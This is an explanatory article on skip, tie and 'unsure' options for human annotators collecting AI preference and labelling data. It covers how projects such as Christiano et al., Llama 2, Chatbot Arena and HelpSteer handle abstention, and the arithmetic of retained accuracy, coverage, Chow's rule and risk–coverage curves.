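# Abstention and skip options for annotators in AI training data collection

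## What does it mean for an annotator to abstain?

Data annotation means attaching human judgements to raw data so that they can be used to train or test a model. The people who do this are called annotators, or usually workers when a project hires them through a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. An annotator abstains when she is shown an item and gives no label for it. Many projects prevent this by using forced choice, where the interface accepts only a label. An annotator who has no idea must then guess, and her guess looks the same as the labels she was certain of. A skip option instead lets her move on without answering. Abstaining can mean several different things, but projects often record them all the same way.

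### What annotators produce

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling, evaluation and the production of new data such as captions. Skip options matter mostly for labelling and evaluation. In a typical labelling task, taken from *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), a worker sees a photograph and answers the question "Is this the Golden Gate Bridge?" *Double or Nothing* compares the conventional interface, which offers only the possible answers, with one that adds "I'm not sure" and another that also lets the worker say how sure she is.

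In evaluation tasks for language models, the annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a numerical score, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

Because any annotator can make mistakes, projects often collect several labels for the same item and keep the majority answer. When an odd number of annotators must each choose between two options, there is always a majority, and a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, which can hide a lot of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref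 and 24% in HelpSteer2. Reward models trained in the standard way favoured one response on those pairs about as strongly as on pairs where annotators agreed.

Projects also check annotators with gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in unannounced. In *Ruddit* (2021), a collection of Reddit comments scored for offensiveness, workers whose accuracy on the gold questions fell below 70% lost access to the task, and the project discarded all their labels. Under such a rule, it matters a good deal to workers whether a skipped gold question counts as wrong.

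### One pair and the ways of not choosing

One example from Zhang and colleagues pairs two responses to a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response, the refusal, explains that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal. The other, the list, starts giving ways to do it. Annotators disagreed about which was better, but an annotator might also choose not to pick one. The readings below are hypothetical.

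| What the annotator does | What she might mean by it here | What the project gets |
|---|---|---|
| Skips without a reason | Any of the meanings below, or boredom, or a slip of the finger | No label, no explanation |
| Answers "unsure" | One response is better, but she does not know whether the methods in the list injure animals | No label, and a record of doubt |
| Calls a tie | She has weighed both and finds them equally good | A label |
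| Calls them incomparable | The refusal is safer, the list answers the question, and she cannot trade one merit against the other | No label, and a sign that the criterion is incomplete |
| Calls both unacceptable | The refusal lectures and suggests no other training method; the list recommends cruelty | No preference, but a verdict on each response |
| Declines the item | Reading about beaten animals distresses her, or she objects to ranking such advice at all | No label, and nothing about quality |
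| Returns the task silently | The project cannot know | Often no record that she saw the pair |

The line between a tie and an abstention is the one with the most direct effect on training. An early and influential system, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the two apart. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer one clip, call the clips equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The system turned predicted rewards into a probability that a person would prefer clip A to clip B:

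$$P = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the predicted rewards, summed over each clip. For a tie, the system stored a target of one half for each clip, so the pair added $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$ to the loss that training minimizes. This term is smallest at $P = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which requires $r_A = r_B$, so a tie pulls the two scores together. An incomparable pair never entered the database, so it had no effect on the scores.

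An annotator who presses "tie" when she means "I can't tell" supplies a false label. If the list in the pet example is harmful advice, her tie pushes its score towards that of the refusal. Survey respondents have long faced a similar temptation. *I have to pick a percentage now*, a study of 20 interviews about how people arrive at survey answers, notes that survey researchers have called "neither" and mid-scale answers a "dumping ground" for indifferent, unsure, ambivalent and refused responses. A tie button is also in the middle of the scale, so annotators can be tempted to use it the same way.

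A dataset can contain ties even when annotators have no option to choose one. The six-point scale that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used for *HelpSteer3-Preference* runs from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction and has no midpoint, though annotators could also answer that neither response was valid. The published score is the rounded average of three annotators' scores. If two annotators slightly prefer the second response (+1 each) and one slightly prefers the first (−1), the average is one third, which rounds to 0 and stands for "A = B", even though no annotator called the pair a tie. Wang and colleagues released such pairs but left them out of reward model training.

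Other interfaces use one option for several different responses. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a separate "Tie" option, but its "Both bad / cannot judge" option covered both a confident verdict that both answers were wrong and an inability to reach a verdict. In *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023), student annotators could leave every question about an article blank if its content made them uncomfortable, but a blank could also result from doubt or oversight.

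Keeping better records takes little effort. *SHADE* (2024), a labelling tool for entities from the game Dungeons & Dragons, records each press of "Skip Page" in a separate field and keeps showing an unfinished item until the annotator completes or skips it. Reloading the page therefore does not count as a skip, and the project can see which entities gave people trouble, though not why.

### Three causes of abstention

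An annotator may abstain because they lack the knowledge the item requires. For *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked the wrong words in German translations of software documentation. They could skip a sentence if they gave a reason. In a trial on 50 sentences, one translator skipped seven, six of them for "Missing Knowledge". Someone who knew the software better could presumably have labelled those six. Wang and colleagues' guidelines similarly require annotators outside the coding pool to flag any task that needs non-trivial code and leave it unrated.

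The item may have no determinate answer. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the label, from impossibility, where the data do not. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each, in slightly different terms. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", "Berlin" could be a location or an organisation, and annotators can only guess until someone writes a rule for cities that stand for governments. A comment containing a reclaimed slur (one that the group it targets has adopted for its own use) may or may not be hate speech, depending on who wrote it. If the writer's identity is missing from the data, neither new instructions nor expertise will settle the label, though expertise helps annotators recognise that something is missing.

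An annotator asked for a preference may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term non-attitude from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it. They looked for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator had scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which the ratings were at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes based on their own reading of the content. Because they selected for inconsistency, this is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. Still, the scores for the reply to "Hello" are hard to explain as a lack of ability.

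Finally, the annotator may be able to judge the item but not want to. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 23.7% named offensive content as a type of question that makes them decide not to complete a task. In the same survey, 20.4% said they had answered such questions untruthfully, which is more worrying for the data because those refusals are recorded as labels. A different annotator might be willing to label the item without being more skilled. Greater skill recovers a missing label only when the first annotator lacked the knowledge to judge the item.

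Declining also can't fully protect an annotator, because she has to read something before she can decline it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported on the well-being of people who rated harmful dialogue. One of them pointed out that the request alone could trigger distress, even if she then moved on to another topic. Few annotators reported harm overall. In 12 of 533 completed surveys from one task, annotators said the task affected them worse than similar work did. The researchers suspected that the freedom to skip had helped, but they did not test this.

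The button an annotator presses to abstain is weak evidence of why they abstained. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models in Urdu, told annotators to choose "unsure / skip" if they could not settle the answer in about a minute of searching, if two or more options stayed equally plausible after checking, or if the question needed specialist background that they could not quickly pick up. More time or an expert might resolve some of those questions, while others may be faulty, and the button does not distinguish between them.

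Asking annotators why they skipped an item helps, though the reason is still one person's diagnosis. In the translators' trial, two professionals skipped the same sentence and gave different reasons. One had skipped seven of the 50 sentences, and the other had skipped only one, as "Source Incomprehensible". That sentence must have been among the seven, because 43 sentences remained after Berger and colleagues removed every sentence that anyone had skipped.

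Misjudging the cause can also cost annotators their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers took low agreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or insufficient data, which replacing the annotators would not have fixed.

### Counting what is left

Suppose an annotator labels 100 photographs under forced choice and gets 80 right. Given a skip option, she skips 20 and labels the other 80, getting 70 right. Coverage, the share of items shown that receive a label, is 80%. Retained accuracy, the share of her labels that are correct, is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Wrong labels fall from 20 to 10, and correct labels fall from 80 to 70. The gain in accuracy depends on which photographs she skips, because skipping 20 at random would leave an expected 64 correct labels out of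 80, the same 80% as under forced choice.

Shah and Zhou describe the choice to skip in terms of confidence, meaning the worker's own probability that her answer is right. The project sets a threshold, and she should skip whenever her confidence falls below it. They restrict this to questions with exactly one correct answer, so it doesn't cover an annotator who has no view about a greeting, because she has no probability of being right about it.

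Confidence can be judged separately on calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who believes she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs correct and did. Resolution, as *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* defines it, is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, item by item. An annotator who reports 60% confidence on every item she gets right and 55% on every item she gets wrong has perfect resolution, even if she is right far more often than she believes. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, as a measure of resolution, is sensitive to response biases, such as a habit of reporting high confidence on every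 item.

Calibration and the ability to distinguish correct answers from errors affect a skip option differently. Suppose annotators skip any item on which their confidence is below 70%. An annotator who reports 75% confidence on every item, and is right on 75% of them, is perfectly calibrated but never skips. Changing the threshold would not help, because she reports the same confidence for her errors as for her correct answers. An annotator who reports 60% when she is right and 55% when she is wrong skips everything, but if the threshold were lowered to 58%, she would skip exactly the items she would have got wrong.

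## Which options do real projects offer, and how often are they used?

Preference projects have no standard option for annotators who can't pick a winner. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate keys for "tie" and "can't tell". Annotators for Meta's *Llama 2* language models (2023) had to choose a response from every pair and then grade how much better it was. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) also forced a choice, with one exception, and the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues), kept the same scale.

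Evaluation projects tend to be less strict. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote on them. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which is about how to score text generators, nine people compared pairs of 35-word passages and could skip a pair if they were undecided.

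| Project | Response options | How an annotator can abstain | What the project does then | Usage rate given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, "tie", "can't tell" | "Can't tell" | Leaves the pair out of the training data | None |
| *Llama 2* | A choice, then four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure" | No separate option; doubt shares the lowest grade | Keeps the pair as a preference | No figures; a chart shows the lowest grade's share growing |
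| Chiang and colleagues | A, B, "tie", "both are bad" | Leaving without a vote | Has no vote to count | 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad"; nothing on leaving |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Six grades with no midpoint, or "neither response is valid" | Skipping the task | Uses the other annotators' answers | Under 10% of samples had fewer than three usable annotations |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | The same seven | Flagging a task and leaving it unrated | Removes the whole sample after one "neither valid" vote | None |
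| *Hacking Generative Perplexity* | First, second, skip | Skip | Not stated | None |

Three of these six interfaces have no reported usage rate. None has a clean abstention rate, meaning the share of pairs shown to annotators that they declined to judge.

### From a "can't tell" key to a merged grade

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to press "can't tell" when they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which a simulated pendulum had to point upwards, the researchers warned contractors to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", where it was off the side of the screen.

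The instructions for the Atari games were stricter. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it, and were asked to minimise "can't tell" answers unless they were truly confused. The practice also gave them less reason to abstain, since they knew the game. The researchers still expected some bad answers despite the "can't tell" option, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random when they fitted the reward model.

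Meta's annotators had no separate option for abstaining. They wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade covers both weak preferences and guesses. For example, a pharmacist comparing two responses about whether it is safe to take two medicines together might use it because both are correct and she mildly prefers the clearer one. Another annotator might use it because she doesn't know whether the medicines interact and has to guess, even though one response in her pair is dangerously wrong.

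The project then can't send the guesser's pair to an expert without also sending the pharmacist's, and can't discard guesses without also discarding mild preferences. The merger also affected the reward model, which Meta's researchers trained to score clearly different responses further apart than similar ones. A small gap suits the pharmacist's pair, but for the guesser's pair it treats the responses as similar when nobody had found them to be.

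The accuracy figures in *Llama 2* don't help to separate faint preferences from guesses. On held-out helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better", 60.9% of those graded "slightly better" and 54.7% of those in the lowest grade, where chance would give 50%. The 54.7% is consistent with annotators having a faint but real preference on every pair in the lowest grade. It is equally consistent with annotators guessing on half of those pairs and having firmer preferences on the rest, which the model matched about 59% of the time.

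The share of pairs in the lowest grade grew over successive batches of data, as the chat models improved. This may be because the responses were becoming more alike. They may also have been getting harder to check, in which case the project needed more knowledgeable annotators. A separate "unsure" option would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### What Arena voters do when neither answer wins

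Chiang and colleagues present "tie" and "both are bad" as buttons for voters who are unsure, but each records a verdict. A voter who can't tell which of two proofs is valid can record a verdict she doesn't hold, leave the site, or, better, keep chatting with both models until one seems stronger. Few annotators on paid projects can collect more evidence like this.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which more than a third were ties (18.7%) or "both are bad" (17.0%). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a lower tie rate, a median of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, rising to 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. Part of the gap may arise because Chiang and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar strength more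 often, which raises the share of ties among all votes above the rate for a typical pair.

Ties should cluster on close match-ups whether voters press the tie button only when two answers are equally good or whenever they can't tell which is better, because close match-ups are also hard to judge. The clustering therefore doesn't show how many ties are actually abstentions.

The usage rate also changes when the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen of the pairs had plenty of votes from each year, and for all fourteen the share was higher in 2024 than in 2023. Taken together, their share went up from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair at different times,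 although voters are identified only by network address, which several people can share. Harder prompts and changes to the website did not account for the increase. Chen and colleagues attribute it to voters getting used to better models and expecting more.

Chen and colleagues treat "both are bad" as a judgement that neither answer met the voter's standard. Given how Chiang and colleagues introduce the button, some of those votes surely express doubt instead. Growing doubt is a less plausible explanation for the rise in these votes, because unsure voters would probably have pressed "tie" more often too, and the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes didn't change either. Voters' ranking of the models stayed the same, but they rejected both answers more often.

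Another project's usage rates can mislead anyone planning a dataset, because an option that 15% of annotators chose last year may be chosen by a quarter of them this year, even on identical pairs.

### What HelpSteer's figures leave out

HelpSteer2 required annotators to choose between two responses unless both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, in which case they could select "neither response is valid". They could also skip tasks they couldn't rate effectively. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that skips and "neither valid" votes together left under 10% of samples with fewer than three usable annotations.

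The figure of under 10% is the share of samples left with fewer than three usable annotations, and the skip rate could be higher or lower. Each sample went to between three and five annotators. If every sample had gone to five, and two of them had skipped each time, annotators would have skipped 40% of their judgements, yet every sample would still have three usable annotations and the reported figure would be zero. The reported figure would be 10%, with a skip rate of only 3.3%, if every sample had gone to three annotators and a tenth of the samples had one skip each.

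HelpSteer3 also handles invalid pairs more drastically than HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 paper describes leaving out the "neither valid" votes, which left some samples short of annotations. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed any sample that received even one such vote, and described this as following the earlier practice. Their guidelines reserve the option for egregious cases, but because one vote removes a sample, the share of samples lost can be much larger than the share of votes. If each annotator independently chose the option 2% of the time, the project would lose about 6% of samples with three annotators and almost 10% with five.

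Different workforces can also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's annotators handled the general, science and coding tasks, and their combined judgements clustered around "better" in each direction. Another vendor's annotators handled the multilingual tasks and hedged more, so their judgements peaked around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor had trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would leave less difference between the responses. Because the two groups were not given the same tasks, the effects of training and prompt difficulty can't be separated.

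### Why designers force a choice

The simplest reason to force a choice is to avoid wasting annotators' time. A typical HelpSteer3 sample has about 2,600 characters of preceding conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, so the annotator reads roughly 6,000 characters before deciding. If she then skips, she has already spent much of the time a label would have taken. Christiano's contractors needed only three to five seconds for an average comparison, so a "can't tell" answer used far less of their time. But forcing a choice saves time only if the extra labels are worth having.

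Designers can argue that they are, because even a weak preference carries some information. The 54.7% in Meta's lowest grade is slightly better than chance. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues seem to offer much stronger support. Their annotators had also scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Separate ratings would have missed those preferences, and an interface with a tie button might have missed them too.

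The 45.5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many annotators judged each pair. Each pair's score is the rounded average of the three judgements that agree most, as in HelpSteer3. If annotators had no preference and picked "slightly better" in a random direction, three annotators would all agree a quarter of the time, and the pair would show a preference. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three would always agree, so every pair would show a preference. Some of the 45.5% is probably real, but this way of combining judgements can also produce agreement by chance.

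The reason designers give most openly for leaving out these options is fear of overuse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues omitted a tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look harder at small differences. They did not compare their scale with one that had a midpoint, so it is unknown whether annotators did look harder. An undecided annotator can also choose "slightly better", and her indecision is then recorded as a preference.

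Some evidence from an AI judge suggests that an option to reject both passages can ruin an evaluation. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, the language model MiniMax-M3 called both passages in a pair poor so often that the resulting ties left it barely able to separate the text generators. Its ranking had almost no correlation with the human evaluators' ranking, while another model, Nemotron, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the humans. Human annotators may not behave like MiniMax-M3, but any who rejected most pairs would also produce too many ties to separate the generators well.

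Forcing people to choose when they don't care about the answer can distort the results. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) explores this with a thought experiment on 55,000 Arena preferences. If 10% of the votes were apathetic, two of the three models examined could move five places on the leaderboard. Nobody knows how common such votes are, and they are hard to filter out because a careless vote often looks just like an arbitrary vote on a difficult pair. Indifferent voters can use Arena's two extra buttons instead of choosing a winner, but they don't have to.

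### Judgements made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection to forced answers. Besides non-attitudes, which are answers with no opinion behind them, they describe constructed preferences, which people form from whatever considerations come to mind when they are asked. Psychologists have long studied such preferences. For instance, people may choose option A over option B when comparing them directly but score B higher when rating each one separately.

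One PRISM annotator rated the same noncommittal reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. A reader could reasonably find the reply balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues think her score depended on which reading came to mind. They classed 14 of their 44 inconsistent cases this way. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

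A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. The designers make a similar case for forcing a choice. But a developer can't tell from one forced answer whether the annotator would choose A in 75% of contexts or 50%, or whether she is reacting to the wording.

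Ghafouri and colleagues' argument supports giving annotators an "unsure" option, tracking how often they use it and not penalising them for it. When many annotators mark an item "unsure", there may be no preference to collect, but annotators who lose money or standing for that answer have an incentive to invent one. The most direct support comes from survey research, where adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. In their own experiments, Ghafouri and colleagues analyse ratings, mostly from existing datasets, and don't compare annotation with and without the option.

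When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, which shows that unstable answers can affect the result. This is a reason to worry about the data, but they applied the filter after the answers were collected, and an "unsure" button might remove quite different answers. They also leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

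An "unsure" button can only record doubt that the annotator notices. Someone who scores one reactor request at 100 and a nearly identical one at 0 doesn't seem to be hesitating over either, so she might well have ignored the button both times. Showing her the same item twice would expose the inconsistency even if she felt no doubt.

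## When does skipping raise the accuracy of the labels that are kept?

A skip option makes the remaining labels more accurate only if the annotator would have done worse on the items she skips than on the items she keeps. Projects can rarely check this directly, because they don't have her answers to the skipped items.

Let $c$ be coverage, $A_k$ retained accuracy, and $A_s$ the accuracy she would have had on the skipped items if the interface had forced her to answer them. Her overall accuracy under forced choice, $A$, is the weighted average of the two:

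$$A = cA_k + (1-c)A_s$$

Subtracting this from $A_k$ gives the gain from skipping:

$$A_k - A = (1-c)(A_k - A_s)$$

In the earlier example of 100 photographs, retained accuracy was 87.5%. The annotator would have got only 10 of the 20 skipped photographs right, so skipping raised accuracy by 0.2 × (87.5 − 50), or 7.5 percentage points. If she could have answered 18 of those 20 correctly, forced choice would have given 88%, and skipping would have lowered accuracy by half a point.

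### A thousand comparisons

Suppose an annotator compares 1,000 pairs of solutions to maths problems, and exactly one solution in each pair is correct. She picks the correct one 90% of the time on 200 easy pairs and 52.5% of the time on the other 800. Under forced choice, she gets 180 + 420 = 600 right, or 60%. The table shows how accurate her remaining labels are when she skips in different ways.

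| How she skips | Labels kept | Correct labels kept | Retained accuracy | Accuracy she would have had on skipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | – |
| Skips every hard pair | 200 | 180 | 90% | 52.5% |
| Keeps 160 easy and 240 hard pairs | 400 | 270 | 67.5% | 55% |
| Skips 600 pairs at random | 400 | 240 | 60% | 60% |
| Keeps the pairs she feels sure of, including 200 deceptive ones | 400 | 210 | 52.5% | 65% |

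The third row is probably the most realistic of the helpful cases. The annotator notices difficulty some of the time, but she skips 40 easy pairs and keeps 240 hard ones. The accuracy of the labels she keeps still rises by 7.5 points.

In the last row, 200 of the 800 hard pairs contain a wrong solution polished enough to look obviously right. She gets only 15% of these right and 65% of the other 600, so her accuracy on all 800 is still 52.5%. She feels sure about the easy pairs and the polished ones, so she keeps those and skips the rest. Retained accuracy falls by 7.5 points, and the project keeps 210 correct labels and loses 390. Coverage is 40% both here and in the third row, so the skip rate alone isn't enough to tell whether skipping helped or did harm.

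People make confident mistakes of this kind. In a test of memory for sentences, *Processes leading to confidence and accuracy in sentence recognition* (2006) found that high confidence went with high accuracy on ordinary items but with low accuracy on deceptive items, which allowed a synonym to stand in for the original word.

Skipping can also raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some kinds of item. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting machine classifiers abstain usually raised their average accuracy but sometimes lowered it for the group on which they did worst. A group's accuracy after abstention is the share of its kept answers that are correct, so a stricter confidence threshold raises it only by removing a larger share of the group's wrong answers than of its right ones.

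The same arithmetic applies to annotators. An annotator might label 900 comments in standard English and 100 in a dialect she half understands. Without skipping, she would get 80% of the standard comments and 60% of the dialect comments right. With skipping, she keeps 600 standard comments and gets 540 right, which raises her accuracy on them to 90%. But she also skips 40 dialect comments, including 30 she would have got right, so her accuracy on the dialect comments falls to 50%. Her overall accuracy still rises from 78% to about 86%, so a team that checks only the overall figure will not see the drop on dialect comments.

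### Better labels or just fewer bad ones

Skipping can raise the accuracy of the kept labels without improving any of them. An annotator who keeps only 200 easy pairs gives them the same answers, including 20 wrong ones, that she would have given under forced choice.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) demonstrated this in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. They gave 71 students the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. Some students wrote their own answers and the others chose from five options. The first time, they had to answer every question and say how confident they were. The second time, they could leave questions blank, and they earned money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. The fine for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one in one group and was ten times as large in the other.

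In the first round, 46.7% of written answers and 63.5% of multiple-choice answers were right across both groups. In the second round, the group with the smaller fine got 76.4% of its written answers and 84.4% of its multiple-choice answers right. Only 1.1% of answers differed between the rounds, so accuracy rose mainly because the answers students left out were mostly wrong.

Because the students had already answered every question, we can estimate $A_s$, which is normally hidden. The group with the smaller fine got 52.5% right in the first round, or about 31.5 of the 60 questions. In the second round, its members gave an average of 30.9 answers and got about 25.6 of them right. They therefore withheld about 29 answers and would have got about six of those right, or 20%.

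When a project pools labels from several annotators, skipping can raise accuracy even if none of them can tell which items they would get wrong. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each sees 100 items. The stronger annotator skips 10 items at random and the weaker one skips 60 at random. The pool then contains 81 + 24 = 105 correct labels out of 130, or about 81%, compared with 75% under forced choice. The gain comes entirely from the weaker annotator contributing a smaller share of the labels, which the project could also have achieved by giving her less work.

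A skip option might also improve the answers themselves, for instance if annotators spend less time on items they can't answer and more on the others. A project could test this by randomly assigning annotators to an interface with or without a skip button, then asking those who could skip for a best guess on every item they skipped. If they were more accurate than the forced-choice group across all items, guesses included, the skip option would have improved some answers. Equal accuracy would suggest that any gain in the kept labels came from selection alone.

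Comparing the groups only on items that both answered would not be enough, because the people who chose to answer a difficult item are probably the ones who knew the answer. The guesses are also imperfect evidence because annotators may rush them. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe a general method for such studies, which combines free and forced answers with confidence ratings.

### Estimating the answers nobody gave

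Machine learning researchers face the same problem with classifiers that abstain. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes a hypothetical customer choosing between two image-recognition services. Each service has a free version that declines some images and a paid version that answers all of them. The customer wants to know how good the paid versions are, but has only the free versions' answers.

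Choe and colleagues treat each abstention as missing data and estimate the score the classifier would have had if it could not abstain. Their method requires some randomness in the abstentions, because if a classifier always declines a certain kind of image, its hidden answers to those images could be arbitrarily bad without the customer knowing.

An annotation project can create this randomness by removing the skip button from randomly chosen items, say one in twenty. If it knows the correct answers to those items, it can estimate forced accuracy, $A$. Suppose $A$ is 60%, and on the remaining items coverage is 40% and retained accuracy is 67.5%. The identity gives $A_s$ = (60 − 0.4 × 67.5) / 0.6 = 55%, provided that removing the button doesn't change how carefully the annotator works.

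The method also requires that, for any given item, the decision to abstain be independent of whether the answer would have been right. Classifiers meet this requirement when researchers test them on fresh data. Human annotators may not, because someone might remember a theorem on Monday and answer a problem, then forget it on Tuesday and skip the same problem. Her Monday answers would then overstate how accurate her Tuesday guesses would have been. Removing the skip button at random avoids this, because the removal doesn't depend on what she remembers.

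A project that might use the hidden answers later needs them to be accurate, but wrong hidden answers are better evidence that the annotator skips the right items. Choe and colleagues discuss an earlier measure of how well annotators choose what to skip, by Condessa and colleagues, which gives a point for each correct answer and each abstention that avoided an error. On the 1,000 comparisons, the annotator who never skips would earn 600 points, and the one who skips every hard pair would earn 560, from 180 correct answers and 380 avoided errors. The measure favours forced choice here because even the answers on hard pairs are right slightly more than half the time, and because it treats losing a correct label as just as bad as keeping a wrong one.

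### Chow's rule

Most projects would not weigh the two equally, and the best time to skip depends on how they weigh them. The theory of classifiers that may decline to answer is called selective prediction or selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among its earliest studies.

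Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $d$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If the classifier's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Answering is therefore cheaper whenever

$$1 - p < d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1 - d$$

Under Chow's rule, a classifier gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds $1-d$ and otherwise abstains, where $d$ is the penalty for abstaining and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. When $d$ is 0.2, the classifier answers only if that probability is above 80%. With two possible answers, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the classifier never abstains if $d$ is more than 0.5.

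Under the rule, an annotator in the example should answer the easy pairs and skip the hard ones for any $d$ between 0.1 and 0.475. If $d$ = 0.4, forced choice produces 400 errors and a loss of 400. Skipping exactly the hard pairs reduces the loss to 340, with 20 from errors and 320 from skips. The annotator who keeps 160 easy and 240 hard pairs has a loss of 370. The one who trusts the polished solutions has a loss of 430, which is higher than under forced choice.

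*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. This helps annotators, who may find it hard to put a number on their confidence but can still tell whether they are sure enough to answer.

Chow's rule needs the estimated probabilities to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in these estimates can stop the rule from giving the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help when an annotator is overconfident about one recognisable type of item, such as code. They wouldn't help with the polished maths solutions unless someone could identify those in advance, and anyone who could do that reliably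 might not need the annotator's label.

### The risk–coverage curve

A project that hasn't settled on a cost can compare all thresholds by plotting risk against coverage. In selective classification, risk is the average loss on the items that the classifier answers, which equals one minus retained accuracy if each error counts as 1. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes ranking the test items by the classifier's confidence score, setting the threshold at each item in turn, and recording the coverage and error rate each time. The area under the resulting curve is the average error rate across evenly spaced levels of coverage.

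For the 1,000 comparisons, put coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical one. An annotator who can separate easy pairs from hard ones perfectly, but knows nothing more, has a curve that runs flat at 10% until coverage reaches 20%. The easy pairs have then run out. Each further label has a 47.5% chance of being wrong, and the risk is

$$R(c) = 0.475 - \frac{0.075}{c}$$

The curve climbs steeply at first, reaching 28.75% risk at 40% coverage, and then flattens as it approaches 40% risk at full coverage. Random skipping gives a horizontal line at 40% risk. The result for the annotator who keeps 160 easy and 240 hard pairs falls between the curve and the line, at 40% coverage and 32.5% risk. The annotator who makes confident mistakes has the same coverage but a risk of 47.5%, which is above the line.

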